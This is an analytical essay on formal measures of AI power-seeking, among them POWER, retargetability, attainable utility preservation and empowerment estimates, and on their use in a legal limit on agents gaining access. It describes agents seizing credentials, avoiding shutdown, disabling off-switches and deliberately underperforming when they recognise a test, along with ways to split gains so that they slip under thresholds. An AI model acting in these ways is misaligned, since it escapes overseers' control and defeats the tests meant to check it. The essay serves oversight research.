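Passwords create the same problem in a compliance test. Suppose a six-digit PIN protects the administrator credentials, and a wrong PIN permanently returns the agent to the ordinary account. Only one of the million possible PINs works, and the ideal agent types it. With γ close to 1, its POWER at the login page is 7/8 (0.875), because it can settle on any of the seven machines. An agent that doesn't know the PIN can count only on the two ordinary machines, for a score of 2/3 (0.667). If it finds the PIN in somebody's email, its score rises by 0.208. POWER stays at 0.875, because the ideal agent could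 have entered the right PIN all along.

POWER doesn't underestimate what a real agent can achieve from a single state, since no real agent can do better than the ideal one. But a compliance test compares two scores, and the difference between two overestimates can be smaller than the agent's real gain. In the PIN example, POWER overestimates the agent's position before the theft, so the test doesn't detect the theft.

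### A fixed policy scores one half everywhere

The obvious repair is to put the real agent into the formula. A tester could record what the agent does in each state, treat the record as a policy π, and replace the optimal value with Vπ, the total reward that this policy collects:

((1 − γ) / γ) × E[Vπ(s, R, γ) − R(s)]

With independent, uniform rewards, this equals 1/2 for every state and every policy. The policy does not depend on the sampled reward function, so the agent visits the same states whichever one the tester draws. The formula is a weighted average of the rewards in those states, with weights that add up to 1. Each reward has a mean of 1/2, so the weighted average does too.

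An agent scores 1/2 whether it takes the credentials and settles on the third machine, divides its time among all five machines, or accepts shutdown. Another symmetric distribution would also give these behaviours equal scores. For example, if exactly one of the eight end states has reward 1, every fixed policy scores 1/8. An asymmetric distribution would produce different scores, but they would only reflect which states have higher average reward under the chosen goals.

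The repair fails because extra options raise POWER only if the agent chooses among them according to its goal. Five machines are worth more than two to an agent that goes to the best one, but not to an agent that goes to the third one whatever its goal.

### Suboptimal POWER

Turner and colleagues propose a better repair in an appendix, which they call suboptimal POWER. It needs a rule, written pol, that specifies how the agent would behave for each combination of goal and discount rate. Roughly speaking, the agent follows the best plan it knows of for that goal. The formula then uses the reward the agent would collect in this way:

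POWER_pol(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V_pol(s, R, γ) − R(s)]

This measure is the same as ordinary POWER if pol always returns an optimal policy, and the same as the failed repair if pol returns the same policy for every goal.

Their example has five final states. Going left leads to a choice between two of them, both easy to find. Going right leads to the other three, but two of those each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that explores at random will soon learn to reach three of the five and will almost certainly never find the other two.

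With uniform rewards and γ = 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2 at the start. Once it can reach three final states it scores 3/4, and if it could reach all five it would score 5/6. The score rises as the agent learns, even though the environment has not changed, so suboptimal POWER would detect the stolen PIN.

Replacing the ideal agent with a limited one can also change which action seeks more POWER. For the ideal agent, going right has a POWER of 3/4 and going left has 2/3, so going right seeks more. For the agent that knows only three final states, going right has a POWER of 1/2 and going left still has 2/3, so going left seeks more.

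### Giving the agent goals by prompt

To compute suboptimal POWER, a tester has to know how the agent would behave under each of many goals. Many current agents receive their goals in a prompt, so the tester could supply the goals that way. The tester would start the agent in a given state, draw a random reward for every state, write the rewards into a standard prompt, and let the agent run. The average reward the agent collects over many such runs estimates its suboptimal POWER in that starting state.

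Unlike the standard calculation, this procedure does not require the tester to solve an MDP or know any transition probabilities, because the sandbox supplies the consequences of each action. With four hundred runs from each of two starting states, the tester could estimate the difference between them with a standard error of at most 0.035, which is small enough to detect a gain of 0.167. The tester still has to choose which states to attach rewards to, and this choice affects the result as before.

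The prompt is a new source of disagreement. One laboratory might write "machine 3 is worth 0.91" while another describes a client who would like the work done on machine 3, and the same agent could follow one prompt and question the other. A regulator would have to publish the prompt's exact wording and the software that connects the agent to its tools, since both are part of pol.

The score may also measure the power of whoever writes the prompts rather than the agent's own power. An agent that serves every prompted goal well gives the prompt writer a great deal of power. The Beijing rule, however, forbids an AI system from increasing "its" power, and an agent that pursued only one goal of its own could get a low score on this test while taking over the company's machines for that goal.

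### The same act by a weaker agent

Suppose an agent finds the best available machine with probability c and otherwise picks an available one at random. Its score is 1/2 + c/6 with the ordinary account and 1/2 + c/3 with the credentials, so taking the credentials raises its score by c/6.

| Chance of finding the best machine | Ordinary account | Credentials | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
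| 90% | 0.650 | 0.800 | 0.150 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.083 |
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.1, the agent with c = 0.5 passes and the agent with c = 0.9 fails, although both took the same credentials. This is defensible if the regulator cares about what an agent could do next, since a weaker agent can do less with its access. But if the company replaces the weaker model with the stronger one and leaves the credentials in place, the new agent starts with power that the old one collected without failing the test.

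A regulator could avoid this by scoring every agent's position with one published reference agent. The tested agent would decide whether to take the credentials, and the score would depend on what the reference agent could then do with them. The same act would get the same score from every laboratory. The regulator would have to replace the reference agent whenever a better one appeared, and scores from before and after the change would not be comparable.

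The prompted test also assumes that the agent is trying to do well. An agent that recognised the test could pick machines at random and score 1/2 from every starting state, so nothing it acquired would measurably improve its score. An agent that refused on principle to use administrator credentials might score similarly, so the score does not distinguish inability from unwillingness.

An agent can deliberately score below its ability but not above it, so its measured score is a lower bound on what it can do. Ordinary POWER is an upper bound, provided that the model of the environment is right. Together, these bounds sometimes allow a verdict that holds even if the agent was holding back. For example, if an agent scores 0.80 with the credentials, and even an ideal agent would score only 0.667 with the ordinary account, the credentials are worth at least 0.133 to the agent, which exceeds the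 limit of 0.1. If the agent scores 0.667 with the credentials, the same subtraction gives zero, and the tester can't tell whether the agent is weak or hiding its ability.

### Retargetability

Suboptimal POWER replaces the ideal agent in the definition but does not show what real agents tend to do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* addresses that question and shows that the theorems require only a decision procedure, optimal or not, that someone can redirect by changing a parameter, such as the goal.

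Take two sets of outcomes, A and B, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in A when its parameter is θ. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, for every θ,

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ)

In the credentials example, A might be shutdown and B the five machines with credentials. A suitable φ swaps the reward of shutdown with the reward of one of those machines. Pairing goals as before then shows that the goals favouring shutdown cannot be the majority.

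Turner and Tadepalli also show that more symmetries guarantee a stronger tendency, a question the 2021 paper left open. If n different permutations each redirect the procedure from A to B, and they never produce the same new goal twice, then in every orbit at least n times as many goals favour B as favour A. There are five ways to swap shutdown with a machine that has credentials, so at least five times as many goals favour the credentials as favour shutdown. The credentials contain two separate copies of the ordinary account's two machines, with one machine left over, so the theorem guarantees a ratio of two to one over the ordinary account. The exact ratio for an optimal agent with γ near 1 is 2.5 to one.

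Many decision rules meet the condition. The table shows how five that do and one that does not would choose among the eight end states under two goals. One goal gives reward 1 to shutdown, the other gives reward 1 to a single machine with credentials, and both give 0 to every other state. Each rule breaks ties at random.

| Decision rule | If only shutdown has value: chance of shutdown / credentials | If only one machine with credentials has value: chance of shutdown / credentials |
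|---|---|---|
| Pick the best state | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Favour better states exponentially (Boltzmann rule, temperature 0.25) | 89% / 8% | 2% / 95% |
| Draw three states at random and take the best | 33% / 48% | 10% / 71% |
| Pick the worst state | 0% / 71% | 14% / 57% |
| Pick any state at random | 12.5% / 62.5% | 12.5% / 62.5% |
| Always pick shutdown | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The first five rules are retargetable from shutdown to the credentials. The last corresponds to what Turner and Tadepalli call a "stubborn" rule, because changing the goal does not change what it chooses. They prove the result for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided that the larger set contains copies of the smaller one. This covers satisficers, which choose at random among all options above a quality threshold, so they have the same tendency as maximisers.

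Retargetability in this sense is broader than the everyday idea of being easy to redirect. The random rule is retargetable even though nobody can steer it, because it never favours shutdown over the credentials and so has no such preference to reverse. The random rule also chooses a destination and then reliably gets there, unlike an agent that presses random keys, which would probably never obtain the credentials.

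Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about what agents tend to do does not require the agents to be optimal, but its measure of power still depends on optimality. Under their definition, a trained policy seeks power when it moves to states with high average optimal value. A regulator who relies on their result therefore still has the PIN problem.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to reinforcement learning, the training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards in the game are so rare that learning algorithms struggled with it for years.

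The analysis divides the screens the player could see after 1,000 steps into those that require leaving the first room and those that don't. The first group is far larger, partly because the player can collect more combinations of items outside the room. An agent that picks the final screen with the highest reward therefore leaves the room under most reward functions.

A real training algorithm has to discover the other rooms first. The deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm published in 2015, explores too little to leave the first room, whatever values the tester assigns to the four kinds of item, so it is not retargetable away from that room. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room, a key must be worth more than a sword, and swapping the two values makes the agent leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect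 Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to be more retargetable still.

The argument is partly informal, and it rests on what these algorithms can find rather than on many training runs with swapped rewards. Its point about ability still seems sound, and it makes testing harder. DQN stays in the room because it lacks the skill to leave, but a tester who sees only its behavior could mistake it for the stubborn rule. A developer could truthfully report that no goal made an agent seize credentials, and the next version could seize them simply because it had learned how.

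In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli thought existing agents were not dangerous because of this kind of incompetence. In their view, reinforcement learning could not yet teach an agent the complex series of actions needed to stay active against its designers' wishes. The UK institute's nineteen incidents do not show agents resisting shutdown, but they make agents' inability much less reassuring.

### Goals compatible with training

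A retargetable training process could produce power-seeking agents under most reward functions, but developers do not pick reward functions at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) consider only goals that fit what an agent did in training. They assume that training gives the agent a goal in the form of a reward function, which may differ from the one the developers used.

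The "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function that makes the trained agent's actions optimal in all the states it visited during training. Krakovna and Kramár illustrate it with the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The set therefore includes both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level. When other researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

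Krakovna and Kramár then place the agent in a state it has never seen, where it can shut down or carry on. Rewards in unvisited states have no effect on behaviour in training, so permuting them gives another goal compatible with that behaviour. The proof swaps the reward of shutdown with that of a recurring state, which the agent can keep returning to.

For example, suppose that γ = 0.9, that shutdown earns 0.9, and that the agent can reach a machine in one step and earn 0.05 for each step it stays there. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, while the discounted visits to the machine add up to 10, so the machine is worth 0.5 in total. If nothing else is worth more than shutdown, the agent shuts down. After the swap, the machine is worth 9 and shutdown only 0.05, so the agent does not shut down.

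The swap works for any recurring state whose discounted visits add up to more than 1. A state where the agent can stay qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away with γ = 0.9, or at most 459 steps away with γ = 0.99. If n recurring states qualify, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The credentials example has seven such states, so the share is at least 7/8.

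Krakovna and Kramár list the simplifying assumptions behind this result:

- the agent learns a goal during training
- training picks that goal at random from the compatible set
- the environment has finitely many states and actions
- no reward is negative
- the discount rate is high
- the agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training

The assumption that the learned goal is chosen at random from the compatible ones matters most. Training may well favour some compatible goals over others. Thorstad's objection that permuted goals reveal little about a particular agent also applies here, although only to rewards in unfamiliar states. CoinRun shows that agents do not always learn the intended goal, but not that every compatible goal is equally likely.

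The ban on negative rewards also matters. Designers often give an agent a small penalty for each step so that it finishes quickly. If each further step gives a reward of -0.1 and shutdown gives 0, an agent with no other rewards does best by shutting down at once.

The last assumption excludes many ordinary deployments. An agent that trained with the ordinary account may now have a chance to take the credentials, but it can still go back to machines it knows from training. The rewards for those machines affect its behaviour in training, so the tester cannot permute them freely, and the theorem does not apply.

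The figure of 7/8 also depends on how the tester describes the computers. If each state records both the machine and which of five projects is open, there are 35 recurring states and the guaranteed share rises to 35/36, although the agent and its access are the same. The result is more useful for deciding where to test. It suggests examining how an agent responds to shutdown in situations unlike its training, where its training record gives the least information about its goal.

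### Retargetability as the tested property

A regulator might test for retargetability itself, without calculating POWER. Turner has suggested training agents in simulated environments with a variety of reward functions and checking how easily their behaviour follows the reward. For a large commercial model, this would mean repeating an expensive training run for each reward function, so testers would probably change the prompt instead. They would give the agent a task that it can do with its ordinary account, then an otherwise identical task that requires the credentials, and see whether it takes them.

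Almost any useful agent would fail a test for retargetability. An assistant that works on whichever machine the user names is retargetable from the ordinary account to the credentials, because the user may name a machine that requires them. Turner and Tadepalli argue more generally that training methods are useful to the extent that they can train agents for many different tasks. A ban on retargetability would therefore cover nearly every general-purpose system along with the dangerous ones. Only systems with one fixed function, such as a thermostat, and systems too incompetent to be redirected would pass.

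Testing only the trained agent also misses part of the problem. Turner and Tadepalli define retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the agent it produces. A developer can train a model to refuse the credentials under every prompt, but someone else with access to its weights may be able to train the refusal away. If the rule also covered the training process, it would prohibit the refusing model too.

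A narrower requirement is more promising. The regulator could require an agent to refuse a short list of actions however it is prompted, such as taking administrator credentials without a person's approval, while remaining easy to direct in everything else. Testers would search for any prompt that makes the agent take one of the listed actions. One confirmed case would fail the agent, and nobody would have to agree on a reward distribution or a discount rate. A pass would mean only that these testers had not found such a prompt. The theorems add little to this test except a reason to expect that, without a deliberate restriction, an agent that can pursue many goals will take the credentials in pursuit of some of them.

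### Turner's later view of the theorems

In October 2024 Turner wrote that he sometimes imagined retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. He feared it might mislead people into thinking optimal policies are useful for forecasting whether reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking agents. Another researcher had told him years earlier that optimal policies in realistic environments are impossibly complex and that we can learn little about real agents from them. Turner had defended them as a simplified first step. He later called this a serious error that had made his work much less influential.

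His main objection to his own work is that it treated reward as the agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, reward determines how training adjusts the network, and the resulting network need not value or pursue reward. Turner and Tadepalli give the same warning in a footnote. An agent rewarded for closing support tickets may have learned to close tickets, to please the customer, or to follow habits that no single goal describes well.

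Turner also worried, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), that some of the policies lobbyists, activists and researchers were asking for in Washington seemed to rest on unsound arguments. A ban on power-seeking would be open to this criticism if it cited the 2021 theorems as proof of how trained agents behave.

He still thinks the theorems reveal something about agents that plan internally and rank the outcomes of their plans, and he considers the 2022 paper better because it might apply to realistic agents and training methods. To use the theorems as evidence about a deployed model, a regulator would therefore have to show that the model makes decisions in roughly this way. Good performance on a task would not be enough, since habits can produce it too.

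Turner's criticism applies less to POWER when it is used as a measurement. The sampled reward functions are a range of trial goals, and the score does not depend on whether the agent holds any of them or on how training works, so POWER can still support a limit on access.

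## Setting the baseline and the threshold

Suppose a regulator has settled the reward distribution, the description of the environment and the reference agent, so that every laboratory gets the same POWER score for every state. To turn that score into a limit on access, the regulator must still choose a baseline to compare it with, decide whether permission excuses a gain in POWER, set the size of gain that breaks the law, and plan for wrong verdicts.

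### Attainable utility preservation

Turner worked on the comparison before he proved the theorems. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), a training method that discourages an agent from causing damage nobody thought to forbid. The designer gives the agent a task and some auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. The agent loses reward whenever an action, compared with doing nothing, changes how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals. If it breaks a vase, for example, it can no longer pursue any goal that involves the vase.

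Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest total reward the agent could attain under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the reward for the task, and λ is the weight on the penalty. The division makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

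Like a difference in POWER, the penalty compares attainable value across many goals, but it counts both losses and gains. Turner and colleagues chose this because a penalty on losses alone would not deter an agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides in the factory keeps options it would otherwise lose, which counts as a gain.

Measuring absolute change, which adds losses to gains, does not suit a ban on increasing power. In the credentials example, with uniform rewards and the ordinary account as the baseline, taking the credentials changes the attainable reward per step by an average of 0.25 in absolute terms. The net gain is only 0.167, because some goals do better with the ordinary account. Accepting shutdown produces an absolute change of 0.33. Under a limit of 0.3 on absolute change, an agent that accepted shutdown would therefore fail,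 and one that took the credentials would pass.

AUP also permits trade-offs that a red line rules out. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty for taking the credentials equals about 0.25 of task reward, so the agent will take them whenever doing so adds more than that to its task reward. A regulator would have to drop the task reward and keep only the comparison with doing nothing.

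The 2019 experiments used five small grid worlds, each with a side effect the agent should avoid. In one, the quickest route to the goal irreversibly pushed a crate into a corner. In another, the agent could disable its own off-switch. A version of AUP that used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary goals and planned nine steps ahead avoided the side effect in all five worlds, while an ordinary learning agent failed in three. A variant that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch, as expected from the argument about shutdown.

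*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a larger trial in SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. AUP used a single auxiliary goal in this trial. On one task, the agent earned 111 percent of the reward of an agent trained without the penalty and caused 39 percent of the side effects. On another, it reduced side effects by only a quarter. An auxiliary goal that a neural network derived from the game's images generally worked better than one derived from them at random.

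These experiments tested whether a penalty can steer an agent during training, which requires much less precision than a legal verdict. In one grid world, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. A laboratory that used five random goals to estimate the gain from the credentials would typically miss the true value of 0.167 by about 0.12. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adds that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often violations will still occur.

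### What counts as doing nothing

A regulator could compare an agent's position with the state at the start of its deployment. This baseline would hold the agent responsible for changes it did not cause, such as an upgrade the company gave to every account. It can also encourage the agent to prevent such changes. In one of the 2019 grid worlds, an agent with this baseline blocked a moving pallet to keep the world as it had been.

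If the agent's position is compared with what would have happened had it never acted, the agent isn't penalized for other people's changes. But this baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own work. Turner and colleagues tested this with a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. The agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

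*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) distinguishes undoing a task's results from undoing the steps taken to complete it. A regulator would want an agent to delete a temporary administrator account after finishing a job, but not to dismantle the servers it had set up for a client. Measured against the baseline, both count as a return to normal. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, warns that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on that change.

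AUP instead uses a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the incentive to put the vase back. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what this baseline misses. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing would also leave the vase to break, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Similarly, a stepwise test would give the same score to an agent that deleted its temporary administrator account and an agent that left it open.

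The stepwise baseline also lets an agent split a large gain into small ones. Suppose an agent with two machines adds three more, one at a time, and rewards are uniform. Its POWER rises by 0.083, then 0.05, then 0.033. Each step is below a limit of 0.1, but they add up to the full 0.167 that the credentials bring. To catch this, the regulator has to choose a period and add up the gains over it.

Delay weakens the stepwise comparison further. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the value is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty is only 1. Turner and colleagues fix this by comparing the action with continued inaction, which ends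 in shutdown, so the penalty is about 250. *Low impact agency* notes that someone then has to decide how far ahead to look.

Doing nothing is dangerous in some tasks. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system driving a car on a motorway, which would probably crash if it stopped acting. They suggest that experts could design a safe default for each such task, but this takes time and is not always feasible. Krakovna and colleagues use the baseline to represent what happens by default, whether or not it is safe, and leave open how to choose it.

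The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is doing nothing and the company automatically shuts down idle agents, keeping the ordinary account counts as a gain of 0.167 and taking the credentials counts as a gain of 0.333. If idle agents keep their accounts, the gains are 0 and 0.167. If the baseline is instead the agent's POWER before it acts, taking the credentials counts as a loss of 0.056.

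In a 2021 interview with Filan, Turner said that some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing, because every move closes off some options. He suggested that in small worlds, where the main danger is breaking things, the default could be the behaviour that maximises power, but added that nobody should use this default in the real world. This default would be useless as the baseline for a ban, since no agent could exceed it.

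The most workable baseline for a ban is probably a written record of an agent's access, made by the company when it deploys the agent. A tester would then compare the agent's later access with that record over a fixed period. Current evaluations of language-model agents often compare what an agent acquires with what its task requires. A written record is easier to check, but it favours companies that grant broad access at deployment.

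### Permission and the word "unduly"

Suppose an agent needs another server. It can rent one with its employer's approval or break into an identical one belonging to a stranger. If both servers give it the same choices afterwards, both actions raise its POWER by the same amount. Nearly everyone would say only the break-in increases the agent's power unduly.

The tester could try to fix this by recording permission in the state, so that a rented server and a stolen one count as different states. But with uniform rewards, every state draws its reward from the same distribution, whatever its label, so swapping "rented" and "stolen" throughout the model would leave every POWER score unchanged.

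The formula can give attempted theft a lower score than authorised access. If the company hands over the credentials, the agent gains 0.167 compared with the ordinary account. If the agent tries to steal them, with an 80 percent chance of success and shutdown if it fails, its expected gain is 0.1. A limit of 0.12 would therefore allow the attempted theft but not the authorised access.

An obvious remedy is to read "unduly" as "without permission". Permission is much easier to check than POWER, because companies already keep records of who may use what. Some security software enforces these permissions while an agent runs. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that grant each use of a tool only the access it needs, without having to calculate how much power that access confers.

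However, permission alone is too weak a condition for a red line. An owner may tell an agent to acquire all the computing capacity it can, and thereby endanger people who never agreed to the risk. An agent could also obtain approval by misleading the person who gives it. And instructions are often vague. For example, "use whatever servers you need" might cover five servers or five thousand.

A regulator could combine the two ideas by setting two limits on an agent's gain in POWER. A gain above the lower limit would need recorded approval from a named person who knew what the access allowed, and a gain above the upper limit would be banned even with approval. The tester would calculate the gain and an inspector would check the approval. POWER could then help enforce a ban on undue gains, but the approval rules and whoever chose the upper limit would determine what "unduly" meant.

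### One threshold for large and small gains

Those limits are hard to set because each additional option adds less POWER than the one before. With uniform rewards, an agent with 50 end states has a POWER of 50/51, or 0.980. If it gains access to 5,000, its POWER rises to 0.9998, an increase of 0.019. An agent that declines shutdown and keeps its ordinary account goes from one end state to two and gains 0.167, almost nine times as much.

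The flattening occurs because POWER measures the reward an agent can expect from its best option, and the best of 50 random options is already close to the maximum. The result would differ for a goal that needs 5,000 servers at once, but uniform rewards over single end states do not represent such goals.

No single limit fits both cases. With a limit of 0.1, an agent with nine end states could never fail the test, no matter how many servers it took, because its POWER is already 0.9 and cannot exceed 1. A limit of 0.01 would catch the jump to 5,000 but would also fail an agent that went from eight machines to nine.

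Other measures move the problem elsewhere. The table compares POWER under uniform rewards with POWER when the agent values exactly one of 5,000 end states. The last row gives Heitzig and Potham's logarithmic measure in bits.

| Measure | Gain from declining shutdown (1 to 2 end states) | Gain from acquiring servers (50 to 5,000 end states) |
|---|---|---|
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.167 | 0.019 |
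| POWER, one valued state in 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.99 |
| Logarithmic measure | 1 bit | 6.64 bits |

The logarithmic measure gives the most sensible comparison because it does not shrink either gain to almost nothing. But it counts every doubling as the same gain. An agent that went from one server to nine would exceed a limit of three bits, while one that went from 10,000 to 50,000 would not. Someone worried about AI systems taking over infrastructure would want the opposite result.

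The regulator could set separate limits for different kinds of gain, such as continued operation, machines and money. This would work if someone could connect each limit to a harm. The mathematics doesn't provide that connection, since POWER can be 0.98 whether an agent's 50 options are data centres or folders.

Competition would also push developers to loosen any limit they set for themselves. Turner told Filan that if every firm had a knob for the amount of impact its AI could have, firms would compete by turning it up a little further each time. A limit set by law would reduce this pressure, but only where the law applies.

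### False alarms

Even a well-chosen limit produces errors. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are real violations. The test catches all ten but also flags 1 percent of the innocent actions, or about 10,000 a day, so only about one flag in a thousand is genuine. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, the company needs more than 200 full-time reviewers.

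Violations are so rare that a test that wrongly flags just 1 percent of innocent actions would flag far more of them than real violations. For half the flags to be genuine, the test could wrongly flag only one innocent action in 100,000. These figures are illustrative, but any test of individual actions will face this problem if nearly all the actions are harmless.

Raising the limit would reduce false alarms but let more violations through. Requiring a second test to flag the same action could also help. If the second test also wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent actions, independently of the first, only about 100 false alarms would remain. But two tests that share a model of the company's computers will tend to make the same mistakes. And if each test caught only 90 percent of violations, the pair would miss about two of the ten.

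Lindner and colleagues describe a related difficulty with AUP and similar methods. In an environment where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, almost everything an agent does looks very different from doing nothing. A strict limit stops the agent from working, while a loose one allows harmful effects. They suggest the problem is less serious when only unusual actions have such effects. A regulator might therefore test only a short list of unusual actions, such as creating an administrator account.

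Testing sets of permissions before deployment also reduces the number of false alarms. If a company deploys 1,000 agents a year and the test wrongly flags 1 percent of them, it has about ten false alarms to investigate that year. The consequences of a mistake matter too. An innocent agent might lose an hour waiting for approval, but a violation of the Sanders–Casar bill could mean prison. A flag that is right once in a thousand times may justify a delay, but it is far too unreliable to justify a conviction.

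### The agent's power and people's power

So far the score has measured only what the agent can do. The public has more reason to worry about what people can no longer do, and the two don't always change together.

Tarsney points out that power, defined as a range of available options, is not inherently rivalrous, so one agent can have more without another having less. In his example, a group of friends ordering a pizza all like the same toppings, and each would give way if anyone asked for something else. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and will not give way, one person can be sure of getting a result only if the others cannot prevent it, so power is at least partly rivalrous.

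The credentials example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a human administrator can use all five machines that the credentials open, and several users can share a machine. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, she has log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of power. If she loses the credentials, she can use only the ordinary account's two machines, which give her 1 bit.

| What the agent does | Agent's gain in POWER | Change in the administrator's power |
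|---|---|---|
| Takes a copy of the credentials | 0.167 | none |
| Takes the credentials and locks her out | 0.167 | −1.32 bits |
| Destroys the credentials and keeps its ordinary account | 0 | −1.32 bits |

A test of the agent's POWER treats the first two cases alike and misses the third. A test of human power would catch the second and third but not the first, even though the agent could use its copy to lock her out the next day. A regulator who wants to act before harm occurs also needs some measure of the agent's power.

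Turner acknowledged to Filan that the damage from side effects seems to concern people's abilities more than the agent's. He said AUP measures the agent's abilities largely because it is hard to list everything a person could do. He hoped that people would not lose too much if they could still correct the agent and it could still do what they want.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes the same criticism of AUP. Its own measure of power uses probabilities based on how people actually behave, so machines behind a password that an administrator could never guess don't add to that administrator's measured power. The measure also gives less weight to goals that take longer to reach.

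They then combine individual scores in a way that protects the people with the least power. If person h has I_h bits, the total is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I_h)

where ξ sets how strongly the measure resists inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2. If one rises to 6 bits while the other falls to 1, the score drops to 0.96, even though their bits now add up to more. An agent could not make up for disempowering one person by giving more power to another who already had plenty.

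The measure requires a model of the environment and a model of human behaviour for every goal on the list. It was designed as an objective for AI systems, which also shaped its assumptions. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham have the AI assume that people expect the worst from it, apart from what it has committed not to do. They chose this assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, and do not claim it is realistic. An inspector who wanted to know how much power people had lost would need a model of what people really expect.

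### The specification problem

Every choice so far has made the test more precise, but most have also left something out. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found the same tension when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers were divided over red lines for AI systems that automate AI research, but those on both sides saw a "specification problem", in which a precise threshold, such as a score on a particular benchmark, becomes disconnected from the danger that prompted it. One participant, a forecasting researcher at a non-profit, said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk.

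Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so the interviews cannot show how common this view is. But the argument applies well to power. The Beijing rule is vague, yet it plainly covers an agent that gains influence over employees. A precise POWER limit based on an official list of machines and budgets would miss this case.

Defenders of a numerical limit can reply that the law already uses many crude thresholds. A speed limit ignores the driver's skill, and a voting age can exclude sixteen-year-olds who are ready to vote. One of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Estimating the risk directly may not give a better threshold. Raman and colleagues note that for rare or new kinds of catastrophe, such estimates may give only a very broad range. They also describe how governments have used training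 compute, an imperfect proxy, as a first filter to select models for closer examination.

The case for a crude limit is strongest when the easiest way to pass the test also reduces the danger, as when drivers slow down for a speed camera. A developer could pass a POWER test by withdrawing an agent's credentials, which makes the agent safer, or by adding the open project to the description of each state, which leaves the agent unchanged. A crude limit is therefore much easier to defend if the regulator writes the description and keeps revising it as developers find gaps.

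The consequences of exceeding a limit also matter. A speeding fine is small, and a model that exceeds a compute threshold usually faces more scrutiny, not a ban. A POWER limit could reasonably be used in the same way, to determine which requests for access a person must review before a company deploys an agent. A developer who thought the score was misleading could explain why to the reviewer, but under a red line that explanation would not help, because exceeding the limit would itself be the offence.

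## Substitute tests for language-model agents

Researchers can already test language-model agents without listing every state of the environment. One method, EELMA, uses recordings of an agent's work to estimate how much its actions influence what happens later. Another, SysAdmin, puts a model in charge of a Linux computer and counts the actions that go beyond what its tasks require.

### How EELMA estimates empowerment

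EELMA comes from *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. It estimates a quantity that the researchers call effective empowerment:

E(π) = average of I(a; s* | s) over the states s that the agent visits

π is the agent's policy, a is its action in state s, and s* is the state a random number of steps later. The mutual information I is the number of bits by which knowing the action improves a prediction of s*. The discount rate γ determines how far ahead s* tends to be, so a tester has to choose it here too.

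Suppose an agent with the administrator credentials will choose one of the five machines and stay there. If it chooses each machine equally often, its choice can carry up to log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information about where it will be later. If it always chooses the third machine, anyone who knows this can predict where it will be without seeing the choice, so its effective empowerment is 0. Song and colleagues get varied behaviour by recording each agent on many tasks, but an agent that took over a company's machines for one fixed purpose, by a predictable route, could still score close to zero.

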